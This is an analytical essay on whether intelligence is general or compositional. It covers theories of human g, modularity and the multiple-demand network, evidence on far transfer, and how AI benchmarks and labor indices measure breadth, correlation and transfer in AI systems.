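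In the equation, someone whose K for memory is 4 instead of 3, and who is otherwise average, ends up with 13.14 in memory and 12.19 in each of the other 15 abilities. Each strength raises the other abilities a little, and these 16 effects add up to a substantial correlation.

Some evidence suggests that abilities help each other develop. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* (Kievit et al., 2017) studied 785 people aged 14 to 25, testing 566 of them twice, about a year and a half apart. Those with larger vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and better reasoners gained more vocabulary. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children* (Kievit, Hofman and Nation, 2019) found the same in 227 children aged six to eight. Neither study changed one ability to see what happened to the other, so something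 else, such as better schooling, could have contributed.

Process overlap theory, which Kovacs and Conway proposed, relies on shared processes instead. A verbal test item requires verbal processes and a spatial item requires spatial ones, but both also require executive processes, such as keeping a goal in mind and ignoring distractions. To answer correctly, a person has to succeed in every domain d that the item involves, so the probabilities multiply:

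P = Π_d exp(s_d) / (1 + exp(s_d)), with s_d = a_d Σ_m (θ_dm − b_d).

θ_dm is the person's level on process m in domain d, b_d is the item's difficulty in that domain, and a_d is how sharply the item separates stronger from weaker people. Within a domain, strength in one process can make up for weakness in another, because the levels add up. Between domains it can't.

Suppose two people each have a 90 percent chance of handling the verbal part of one test item and a 60 percent chance of handling the spatial part of another. Both items also make executive demands, which the first person has a 95 percent chance of meeting and the second a 40 percent chance. The first person then gets the verbal item right 86 percent of the time and the spatial item 57 percent, while the second gets them right 36 and 24 percent of the time. Weak executive control lowers both scores and shrinks the gap between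 them from 29 percentage points to 12, so the scores reflect less of the difference between verbal and spatial ability. This would explain why tests correlate more strongly in groups with lower average ability.

The evidence for process-overlap theory is mixed. *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* (2023) reports that people did worse on a difficult matrix test when a second task occupied their executive control, but not when it occupied only their verbal or visual memory. However, *In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory* (Frischkorn and von Bastian, 2021) reports that the common factor in several executive tasks was general processing speed, which some researchers had long proposed as the basis of g.

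Neither theory disproves a general ability. The simulation with equal links implies exactly the same correlations as a model with one common cause. So g is equally compatible with a single mechanism and with many parts that interact or overlap.

### How much of the mind is modular

In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), Jerry Fodor proposed that the mind is only partly modular. His modules are much more restricted than the reusable components of an AI system. Each handles one kind of input, works quickly and automatically, and can't use knowledge from the rest of the mind. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal even to someone who has just measured them.

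Fodor thought that perception and language comprehension work this way but that reasoning doesn't, because anything a person knows might be relevant. A detective might solve a burglary with a fact about tides. The main objection is that this view leaves the most intelligent part of the mind unexplained. A system that compared every belief with every other would take far too long, and Fodor himself doubted that cognitive science could explain how people avoid that comparison.

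Leda Cosmides and John Tooby defend massive modularity, the view that reasoning also consists of specialized systems. They argue that natural selection would favor such systems because avoiding predators, choosing a mate and catching cheats are such different problems. Their best-known evidence is that people do much better on Wason's card task when the rule says that anyone who takes a benefit must meet a requirement. Cosmides and Tooby infer that people have a specialized system for detecting cheats, but Dan Sperber and colleagues found in 1995 that people also do better with rules unrelated to cheating if the wording makes possible violations stand out.

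The philosopher Peter Carruthers, another defender, thinks modules can share more information than Fodor thought. He suggests that composition happens when people rehearse sentences and actions in their imagination, which makes the output of some modules available to others.

Fodor's main objection was that something has to recognize a social exchange before a cheat-detecting module can process it. Whatever does this must consider all kinds of situations, so it has to be more general than the module. Drexler's pool of specialized AI services has the same problem with its coordinator. Carruthers could answer that modules compete for input and need no coordinator, but it isn't clear that competition would select the right modules for an unfamiliar problem.

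### A network for many kinds of task

Brain studies suggest that people have both specialized systems and a shared one. The neuroscientist John Duncan coined the term "multiple-demand network" for a set of mainly frontal and parietal regions that become more active during many kinds of difficult task, from holding things in memory to solving new problems. *Task and stimulus coding in the multiple-demand network* (2024) describes a map based on 449 people, in which ten of the 180 regions in each hemisphere responded strongly to all three kinds of demand tested and another 17 responded more weakly.

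Evidence from brain damage is more informative than evidence from brain activity, because a region could become active when a task is difficult without helping to solve it. According to *Spatiotemporal characterisation of information coding in the multiple demand network* (2026), people with more damage to this network lose more fluid intelligence, while damage to nearby language regions has no such effect. *A Domain-General Cognitive Core Defined in Multimodally Parcellated Human Cortex* (2020) links the network to the need to select and assemble the steps of a task, which would make it something like a router that can also build chains.

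Duncan's experiments on "goal neglect" show how this kind of control fails. Kovacs and Conway describe a task in which people watch two streams of letters and digits and read aloud only the letters on one side. Near the end, they see either a plus sign, which means they should watch the right side, or a minus sign, which means the left. Some people ignore the sign, although they can repeat the instruction correctly afterwards. Hardly anyone with above-average fluid intelligence does this, but nearly everyone more than one standard deviation below average does.

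More complicated instructions increase neglect even when the task itself gets no harder. Rules can cause errors even when people know those rules don't currently apply, as *Fluid Intelligence Predicts Novel Rule Implementation in a Distributed Frontoparietal Control Network* (2017) notes. People seem to have trouble keeping the right operation selected when several others are available.

### Reusing parts of a task

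Researchers can also look for reuse directly in neural activity. In *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces*, Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2025) trained two monkeys to judge colored shapes and respond by looking toward a corner of the screen.

| Task | What the monkey judged | Where it had to look |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | Shape | Upper left for a "bunny", lower right for a "tee" |
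| C2 | Color | Upper right for red, lower left for green |
| C1 | Color | Upper left for green, lower right for red |

C1 combines the judgment from C2 with the responses from S1. The researchers recorded neurons in five brain areas and trained a program, called a classifier, to read the color category from activity during C2. It could also read color during C1, even though the monkeys were looking in different directions. Another classifier, trained to read the response during S1, also worked during C1. The brain evidently used much the same pattern of activity for a part of a task in each task that included it.

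During C1, color information appeared about 63 milliseconds before response information. The strength of the color signal on a given trial also predicted the strength of the response signal. We would expect both findings if one operation passed its result to another.

The monkeys got no cue when the task changed, so they had to infer it from their rewards. When C1 followed a period in which shape had mattered, the classifier's accuracy for color rose from 64 to 69 percent as the monkeys learned, while its accuracy for shape fell from 53 to 49 percent, roughly chance. These changes are small, but they suggest that the brain selects operations by strengthening some signals and weakening others, much like soft routing.

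The shared color pattern was clearest in the lateral prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. It was weaker and later in three of the other areas and undetectable in the fifth. The monkeys had also practiced all three tasks for months, so a stronger test would teach them only S1 and C2 and then measure how quickly they learned C1. Transfer may depend on what the tasks share. In *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* (2026), one part of a task's structure carried over to a new version early in learning, probably because the shapes stayed the same. Another part, which came with new colors, took weeks.

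People can perform some new combinations of mental operations immediately. Experiments by Michael Cole and colleagues used three kinds of rules, with four rules of each kind, to make 4³ = 64 tasks. Participants practiced only a few of them. A new task might be to decide whether two words both name something sweet and, if so, to press a button with the left index finger. *Cognitive Control*, a review, reports that people can respond correctly on the first trial of a new combination. Classifiers trained on brain scans from familiar tasks also identified the same rules in scans from new tasks, again in the lateral prefrontal cortex.

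These participants already knew what "sweet" meant and how to press a button, and the instructions specified exactly what to combine. Most of the neural network experiments also supplied the sequence of operations, so they share this limitation.

### Switching, holding and transferring

Switching tasks slows people down even when both tasks are easy. People who alternate between judging whether a digit is odd and whether a letter is a vowel often take an extra 0.1 to 0.2 seconds to respond after each switch. Part of this delay remains even when they know the switch is coming and have more than a second to prepare.

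Working memory also limits how many intermediate results a person can combine. Nelson Cowan's widely used estimate is that it holds about four separate items. Knowledge helps by letting people group several items into one. For example, someone who knows of the FBI and NASA can remember the letters F, B, I, N, A, S and A as two items instead of seven. Chess masters similarly recognize tens of thousands of meaningful arrangements of pieces.

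That knowledge seems to help little away from the chessboard. Psychologists distinguish near transfer, in which practice helps with closely related tasks, from far transfer, in which it helps with very different ones. In *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (2017), Sala and Gobet combined studies of children who learned chess or music or trained their working memory. They measured benefits in standard deviations (SD). A gain of 0.45 SD would move an average child from the 50th to the 67th percentile.

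| Training | Far transfer, compared with no activity | Far transfer, compared with another activity |
|---|---|---|
| Music | 0.25 SD | 0.03 SD |
| Working memory | 0.18 SD | 0.05 SD |

The second comparison is fairer because any new activity may raise children's expectations and motivation. Chess showed a larger overall benefit of 0.34 SD, but the only study that compared it with another activity found 0.10 SD. Memory training did improve performance on other memory tasks, by about 0.45 SD in both comparisons.

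Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, later pooled results for children and adults and added video games and games that involve physical exercise. Far transfer averaged 0.12 SD before corrections. It fell to 0.00 when they included only comparisons with groups that did another activity and corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results. *Training Willpower* (2022) is less negative. Four of the 16 meta-analyses it covers found significant far transfer. Part of the difference may come from definitions, since that review counts improvement on any untrained executive skill as far transfer.

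These results are evidence against mutualism, though perhaps not decisive. In the simulation above, a lasting increase in one ability raises each of the others by a sixth as much. If memory training permanently added 0.45 SD, other abilities should eventually gain about 0.08 SD, which a typical study would be too small to detect. But the pooled result is zero, which makes even a gain of that size unlikely. A defender of mutualism could reply that brief training improves performance without raising K, in which case the gains should fade under the model.

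Years of schooling are a better test of whether broad abilities can improve. A 2018 meta-analysis by Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob estimated that each additional year of education raises IQ by one to five points. But school teaches many skills at once, including some that help on intelligence tests, so the gain doesn't have to come from improving one general ability.

### Old parts and new problems

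Composition is a very good explanation of how people can follow new instructions, and it also fits the pattern of transfer between tasks. *Does chess instruction improve mathematical problem-solving ability?* (2017) describes Thorndike and Woodworth's old theory that practice on one task improves another to the extent that the two share elements. Memory training shares many elements with other memory tasks, but algebra problems don't contain patterns of chess pieces.

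So weak far transfer isn't evidence against composition. It does count against the idea that people have one general ability they can strengthen by practicing any demanding task. People could still have a general ability that training barely changes.

Composition explains much less about how people acquire operations. A child who doesn't understand fractions can't learn them just by following instructions that assume that understanding. Some new concepts may be arrangements of older ones, but a theory of learning has to explain how the child finds the arrangement and when practice turns it into a single operation that takes little effort.

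It also doesn't explain how people decide what to combine when nobody tells them, as in the ARC-AGI-3 games. The multiple-demand network probably helps with this kind of problem, but we can know where control takes place without knowing how the brain picks a useful next step. Fodor's detective has to think of the tides before she can reason about them, and we still have no good account of how she thinks of them.

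## How widely abilities transfer in AI systems

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, yet practicing one skill rarely improves an unrelated one. Arguments about the generality of AI systems often blur this distinction between correlation and transfer. Correlation is whether the systems that do well on one kind of task also do well on others. Transfer is whether learning one task helps a system perform or learn another. Both differ from breadth, which is how many kinds of task a system does well. A collection of separately built programs could have great breadth and no transfer. Scores could also correlate strongly across many such collections just because some developers had more money to spend on every part.

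### Ten abilities and one score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) offers the most detailed measure of breadth so far. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the taxonomy of human abilities described in the previous section, but leaves out physical abilities such as motor skill.

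Each of the ten abilities is worth ten points, divided among narrower abilities. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, has four points for induction, two for deduction, two for working out what other people believe, one for planning and one for adaptation. People grade the answers by hand, using whatever tests they judge best at the time.

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
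| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

A third of the 30-point gain came from visual and auditory processing, on which GPT-4 had scored zero. Most of the rest came from reasoning, mathematics and reading.

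The zeros for memory storage are the most striking result. A colleague could easily answer the test questions, such as what address someone mentioned earlier in the day or how a draft read yesterday ended. Hendrycks and colleagues think that reading very long histories masks this weakness in AI systems, and that searching the web masks their unreliable recall. They call such workarounds "capability contortions" and expect them to fail on jobs that need weeks of accumulated context.

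With a harness that saves notes, a model could answer many of the storage questions, as Otto could with his notebook. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a real memory might be a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights as the model gains experience. That module would also be an added part, so they object less to modularity than to a model having to reread records of its past whenever it needs them.

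The total is hard to interpret because every ability counts equally. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, gives the example of a system that scores 90 percent on speed and nothing on memory storage, which earns nine points for speed although it forgets everything between sessions. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) notes that the total is an arithmetic mean, which lets a strength make up for a weakness. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, would give GPT-5 zero, because a single zero score makes the product zero. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves recommend reporting all ten scores.

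A high total wouldn't show much about transfer either. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the definition covers many domains but doesn't require success under new conditions. Memory storage, induction and adaptation, the parts that most directly test whether a system can work out or retain something new, make up 15 of the 100 points.

No model newer than GPT-5 seems to have an official score. In August 2026, the project's website, by Hendrycks and colleagues, still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) also uses the 2025 scores. The often-quoted 57 percent is the score of GPT-5, which several generations of stronger models have since replaced.

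### A standard based on real people

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a well-educated adult but don't test one. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a paper from Google DeepMind, propose to measure the human side as well. They list eight basic faculties:

- perception
- generation (producing text, speech or actions)
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
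- metacognition, or knowing and managing one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting distraction

Problem solving and social cognition complete the ten. These two are composite, because they require several of the basic faculties to work together.

In this procedure, evaluators first give an AI system private tasks for each faculty, with independent checks. They then give the same tasks, instructions and tools to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. Finally, they report what percentage of those people the system outperforms on each faculty.

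One proposed milestone is to score above the human median on all ten faculties. Burnell and colleagues describe such a system as matching at least half of the sample, which is true of each faculty separately. But few people would reach the milestone. If the faculties were unrelated, only 1 person in 2¹⁰, or about one in a thousand, would be above the median on all of them. If every pair correlated at 0.5 and the scores followed bell curves, one in eleven would be. The milestone therefore requires a more even profile than most people have.

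The paper shows profiles only for hypothetical systems, because many of the necessary tests don't exist. It lists learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition as the areas with the largest gaps in testing. Burnell and Kelly (2026), in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, announced a public contest to build the missing tests.

### Paid remote work

Testing AI systems on actual jobs avoids having to decide which abilities matter. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses projects that freelancers had already been paid to complete. The researchers kept 240 projects from material supplied by 358 freelancers on the platform Upwork (Scale Labs, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*). The work includes product design, animation, architecture, audio editing and data analysis. Projects took the freelancers a mean of 28.9 hours and a median of 11.5.

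The AI system receives the client's brief and files. Three trained evaluators then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

| Date | Best system | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

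The November figure comes from a ranking reported in *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), an article on the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen. Claude Opus 5.5 came second with 21.3 percent and GPT-6 Astra third with 20.8 percent. Astra scored nearly perfectly on the ARC-AGI-3 games but completed only half as many projects as Fable 5.2. Skill at exploring unfamiliar games evidently doesn't guarantee skill at design and document work.

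These rates measure whole systems, and more than the models changed between tests. At launch, each agent had a budget of $30 per project. By July, according to Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5. A second agent criticized the work as a demanding client would, and the first revised it until the critic accepted it or the budget ran out. The center reports that this helped but doesn't say by how much, so we can't tell how much of the rise from 2.5 to 15.8 percent is due to better models.

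In the July results, AI systems' success rate stayed flat or rose slightly as projects took people longer. If each hour of human work added the same risk of error, success should have fallen steeply. Hours are evidently a poor measure of how many difficult steps a job has for a machine. Current systems can finish some digital art in minutes, but in July AI systems still could not transcribe music, which a skilled person can do quickly.

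Some of the hardest projects involve composition in the everyday sense that many files have to agree. A 3D model of a house, for example, has to be correct from every side and match the floor plan. Even if each file is good on its own, the project doesn't work if the files describe slightly different houses.

The human standard is also unusual because it compares one AI system with hundreds of specialists, each working in their own trade. A sound engineer isn't less intelligent for being unable to design a ring, and hardly any freelancer could complete 41 percent of such a varied set of projects. By that measure, Fable 5.2 already has greater breadth than almost any individual, although it is still worse than the relevant professional on most projects.

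Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, warn that the projects are too well defined and self-contained to show that a system could do a whole job. Freelance briefs contain most of what the worker needs, whereas employees often have to find out what their task is. To test something closer to a whole job, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models work from their own research organization, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to gather context and use tools. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65 percent of the grading criteria on average, which doesn't mean that 65 percent of their work was ready to use. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two in the title, and found that none met the standard for an employee.

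### Whether people had the same help

A comparison between a person and an AI system can be unfair in either direction. If the system can search the web and the person can't, a history quiz will measure web access more than knowledge. If the person can take notes and the model loses its earlier context, the model will score lower because of its harness.

| Test | What it tested | Human standard | Same aids? |
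|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-ability definition | GPT-5 in its automatic mode | A described adult, with no sample | No side-by-side trial |
| DeepMind's framework | Whole systems, once the tests exist | A representative sample | Yes, by design |
| Remote Labor Index | Agents with software, a critic and a budget | One paid professional's finished work | Similar software, different limits on time and money |
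| Epoch's work tasks | Models that gather context and use tools | Epoch's standard for employees | No matched trial reported |
| ARC-AGI-3, Provider Adapter | A model with managed history | First-time players | No, since only the model had a written record |

Burnell and colleagues favor testing whole systems because companies often don't disclose how their products work, and the parts may be impossible to separate. They accept the awkward consequence that a model becomes more intelligent when it gets a better harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

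The rule that people should get the same tools as the AI system works well for a calculator or a search engine, but not when one of the tools is another language model. A person with access to a strong model could submit its answers, so the human baseline would partly measure AI. Evaluators could instead report two baselines, one for people with ordinary software and one for people with AI assistance. The first would show whether a system matches human ability, and the second would show whether a person still adds anything to the AI's work.

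### Why scores rise together

Benchmark scores correlate across models, just as test scores do across people. Factor analysis can summarize these correlations, with each model taking the place of a test-taker. A related method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted sum of the scores that accounts for as much of the variation as possible. If n tests all correlate equally, with correlation r, the share it accounts for is

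(1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

With five tests and r = 0.5, the share is 60 percent. Even with r = 0 it is 20 percent, because the sum can always reproduce one of the five tests.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) applied this method to 19 models and five benchmarks covering general knowledge, mathematics, programming and science. The first component accounted for 90 percent of the variation. In the simple formula, this corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.88.

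Ilić and Gignac used a much larger sample of 591 models in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023). According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), their benchmarks correlated at 0.73 on average, and every benchmark loaded heavily on a common factor. The average loading was 0.81, which when squared implies that the factor explains about 66 percent of the variation, compared with the 40 to 50 percent typical of human tests. An earlier study of 29 models found an average correlation of only 0.56, so the result depends on which models and benchmarks researchers include.

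The common factor could simply be scale. Larger models with more training tend to do better on almost everything, and language models differ in size far more than adults differ in age or schooling. Similarly, shoe size correlates with vocabulary among children aged 4 to 16 because both increase with age.

This effect could be strong. Suppose a model's score on each of two tests is the sum of a size effect, with a variance of 4, and an unrelated skill specific to that test, with a variance of 1. The scores will then correlate at 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8 across all models, but not at all among models of the same size. Hendrycks and colleagues cite Ilić and Gignac, among others, for the finding that scores do correlate highly with the amount of computation used in initial training.

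Developers train on much of the same public text and often aim for the same benchmarks, which could raise the correlations further. Many open models are also modified copies of a few originals, so a sample of 591 may contain far fewer independent cases.

Human g could also reflect common causes such as health and schooling, but psychologists normally compare people of similar age, which removes age differences, the most obvious counterpart of scale in AI models. A closer comparison would use models trained with equal computation on different mixtures of data. If the models that were better at programming were also better at law, scale could not explain the correlation.

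Factor analysis also can't detect an ability that every model lacks. If all models score zero on memory storage, those scores don't vary, so they can't correlate with anything. A strong common factor can therefore exist even when all the models share a serious gap.

The same caution applies to Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one number per model. A single number is a good summary only to the extent that the scores rise and fall together. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead the index but didn't meet Epoch's employee standard, so the index can rank models accurately without showing how far the leaders are from a human level.

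### Practice with games

Researchers have to follow what a system learns to find evidence of transfer. Video games have long been useful for this because researchers can measure how much a player practices. In 2015 DeepMind's program DQN learned 49 Atari games from the screen image and the score. It reached more than 75 percent of a professional game tester's score on 29 of them. DQN practiced each game for the equivalent of about 38 days, while the tester practiced for about two hours.

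DQN used the same method for every game but trained a separate network from scratch on each, so what it learned in one game didn't help in the next. By 2021 another program, EfficientZero, had roughly matched the human score on the median game in a set of 26 after only two hours of play, but it too learned the games separately. The human tester had an advantage in both comparisons, since anyone who plays a game with keys and ladders already knows what keys and ladders are for.

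Neither people nor models can practice ARC-AGI-3's games beforehand, yet scores on it rose very quickly. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported only 0.43 percent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 percent for Opus 4.7, and Astra later came close to 100. Astra's result shows rapid learning from early levels of a game to later ones, but it does not show whether that learning transfers between games. In Lehmann and Vahdati's experiment, revising a harness helped much less on other games than on the practiced ones.

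### What further training does to other skills

Fine-tuning a model on one task can improve its performance on other tasks (positive transfer) or worsen it (negative transfer). Suppose researchers fine-tune a model to process invoices, then contracts, then schedules, and test it on all three after each stage. Before fine-tuning, it scores 20 percent on each.

| After training on | Invoices | Contracts | Schedules |
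|---|---|---|---|
| Invoices | 80% | 35% | 22% |
| Contracts | 70% | 85% | 25% |
| Schedules | 60% | 80% | 75% |

If R_ij is the score on task j after stage i, b_j is the score before any training, and T is the number of tasks, two common measures are

forward transfer = average over j > 1 of (R_{j−1,j} − b_j)

backward transfer = average over j < T of (R_{T,j} − R_{j,j}).

Forward transfer measures how much the score on a task changes before the model trains on that task. Here contracts had risen by 15 points and schedules by 5, an average of 10. Backward transfer measures how much scores on earlier tasks change after the model trains on later ones. Invoices fell from 80 to 60 and contracts from 85 to 80, an average change of −12.5. The model benefited from its earlier training but also forgot part of it, and the final scores alone would not show either effect.

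The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen demonstrated this kind of forgetting in 1989. They taught a small network to add one to other numbers and then to add two, and it quickly lost the first skill. Putting skills in separate modules avoids this forgetting, but it also prevents a new skill from improving an old one unless the two share a component.

The training method seems to strongly affect how widely abilities transfer. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 open models trained for reasoning. Most of the models that had become good at mathematics did not improve similarly in other domains. The researchers then trained copies of one model on mathematics alone, using different methods. Reinforcement learning produced gains that carried over beyond mathematics, while training on worked solutions to imitate often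 damaged general abilities. This fits the smaller experiment by Yuan and colleagues, in which reinforcement learning on string functions carried over to Countdown.

Abilities may also be transferring more widely in robotics. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes Anthropic's claim that Fable 5.2 can control robots on tasks it was never explicitly trained to do, such as unscrewing a bottle cap. Anthropic also reports that the model outperformed most AI systems built specifically for robots on RoboDojo, a public benchmark with a simulated two-armed robot. These results are hard to reconcile with Drexler's expectation that a single system would do badly at both conversation and physical control. However, the claims come from the model's developer, and the model could have seen related material in training even if it was not explicitly trained on these tasks. The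 announcement also gives no human baseline, and most people would find it easy to unscrew a bottle cap.

### Learning on the job

Burnell and colleagues note that many current AI systems learn only during training or from the text they are given, and argue that a robust system should also retain new knowledge and skills over time. People can do this, so an employee who makes a mistake in the first week can usually avoid it in the second.

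A strong model can learn a lot from the text in front of it. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, published in his newsletter One Useful Thing, Ethan Mollick describes asking Fable 5.2 to turn a tiny USB keyboard into a game console. He knew of no public instructions for this. The model read the code of two programs that control the device, worked out how to operate its lights and knob, and wrote six playable games on the first attempt. Most people would call this learning to use an unfamiliar device, but the model would have to work it out again in a new session unless the system had saved what it found.

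A fair test of lasting learning would give an AI system and a group of new employees the same 40 tasks at an unfamiliar organization, with the same corrections after each one. A second copy of the system would lose its saved memory after every task. If the first copy did much better than the second on the last ten tasks, the difference would come from what it had retained. People's memories can't be erased, so the comparison for them would be a new group that attempts only the last ten tasks. The test should let both the AI system and the people take notes, since employees normally do.

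If the last ten tasks included a different client, such an experiment would also show how widely the system's improvement transfers. The system might have remembered that one client wants dates in a particular format, which is useful but narrow, or it might have learned to ask every client about formats before starting.

### Gaps that have narrowed since 2025

GPT-5 scored zero on adaptation in the ten-ability test, which measures it with a card-sorting task whose rule the player must infer from feedback. The ARC-AGI-3 games require much the same skill in a more complicated setting. Astra's results make it likely that the strongest systems have closed this gap, although nobody has published an updated score for the card-sorting task.

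The gap on self-contained paid work has narrowed, but Fable 5.2 still failed 58.7 percent of the freelance projects. The Center for AI Safety reports that the automation rate is doubling every three months, but a percentage can't keep doubling, and the remaining projects may be harder than the ones systems already complete.

Other weaknesses found in 2025 have no comparable retest. GPT-5 scored zero out of four points for avoiding made-up facts and zero out of two for visual reasoning, such as rotating shapes mentally. The ability to control a robot from camera images suggests that visual reasoning has improved, but some robot tasks don't require mental rotation.

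Memory is the hardest case to judge, because few studies have yet measured whether systems with saved notes improve over months of work and apply what they learned in one job to another.
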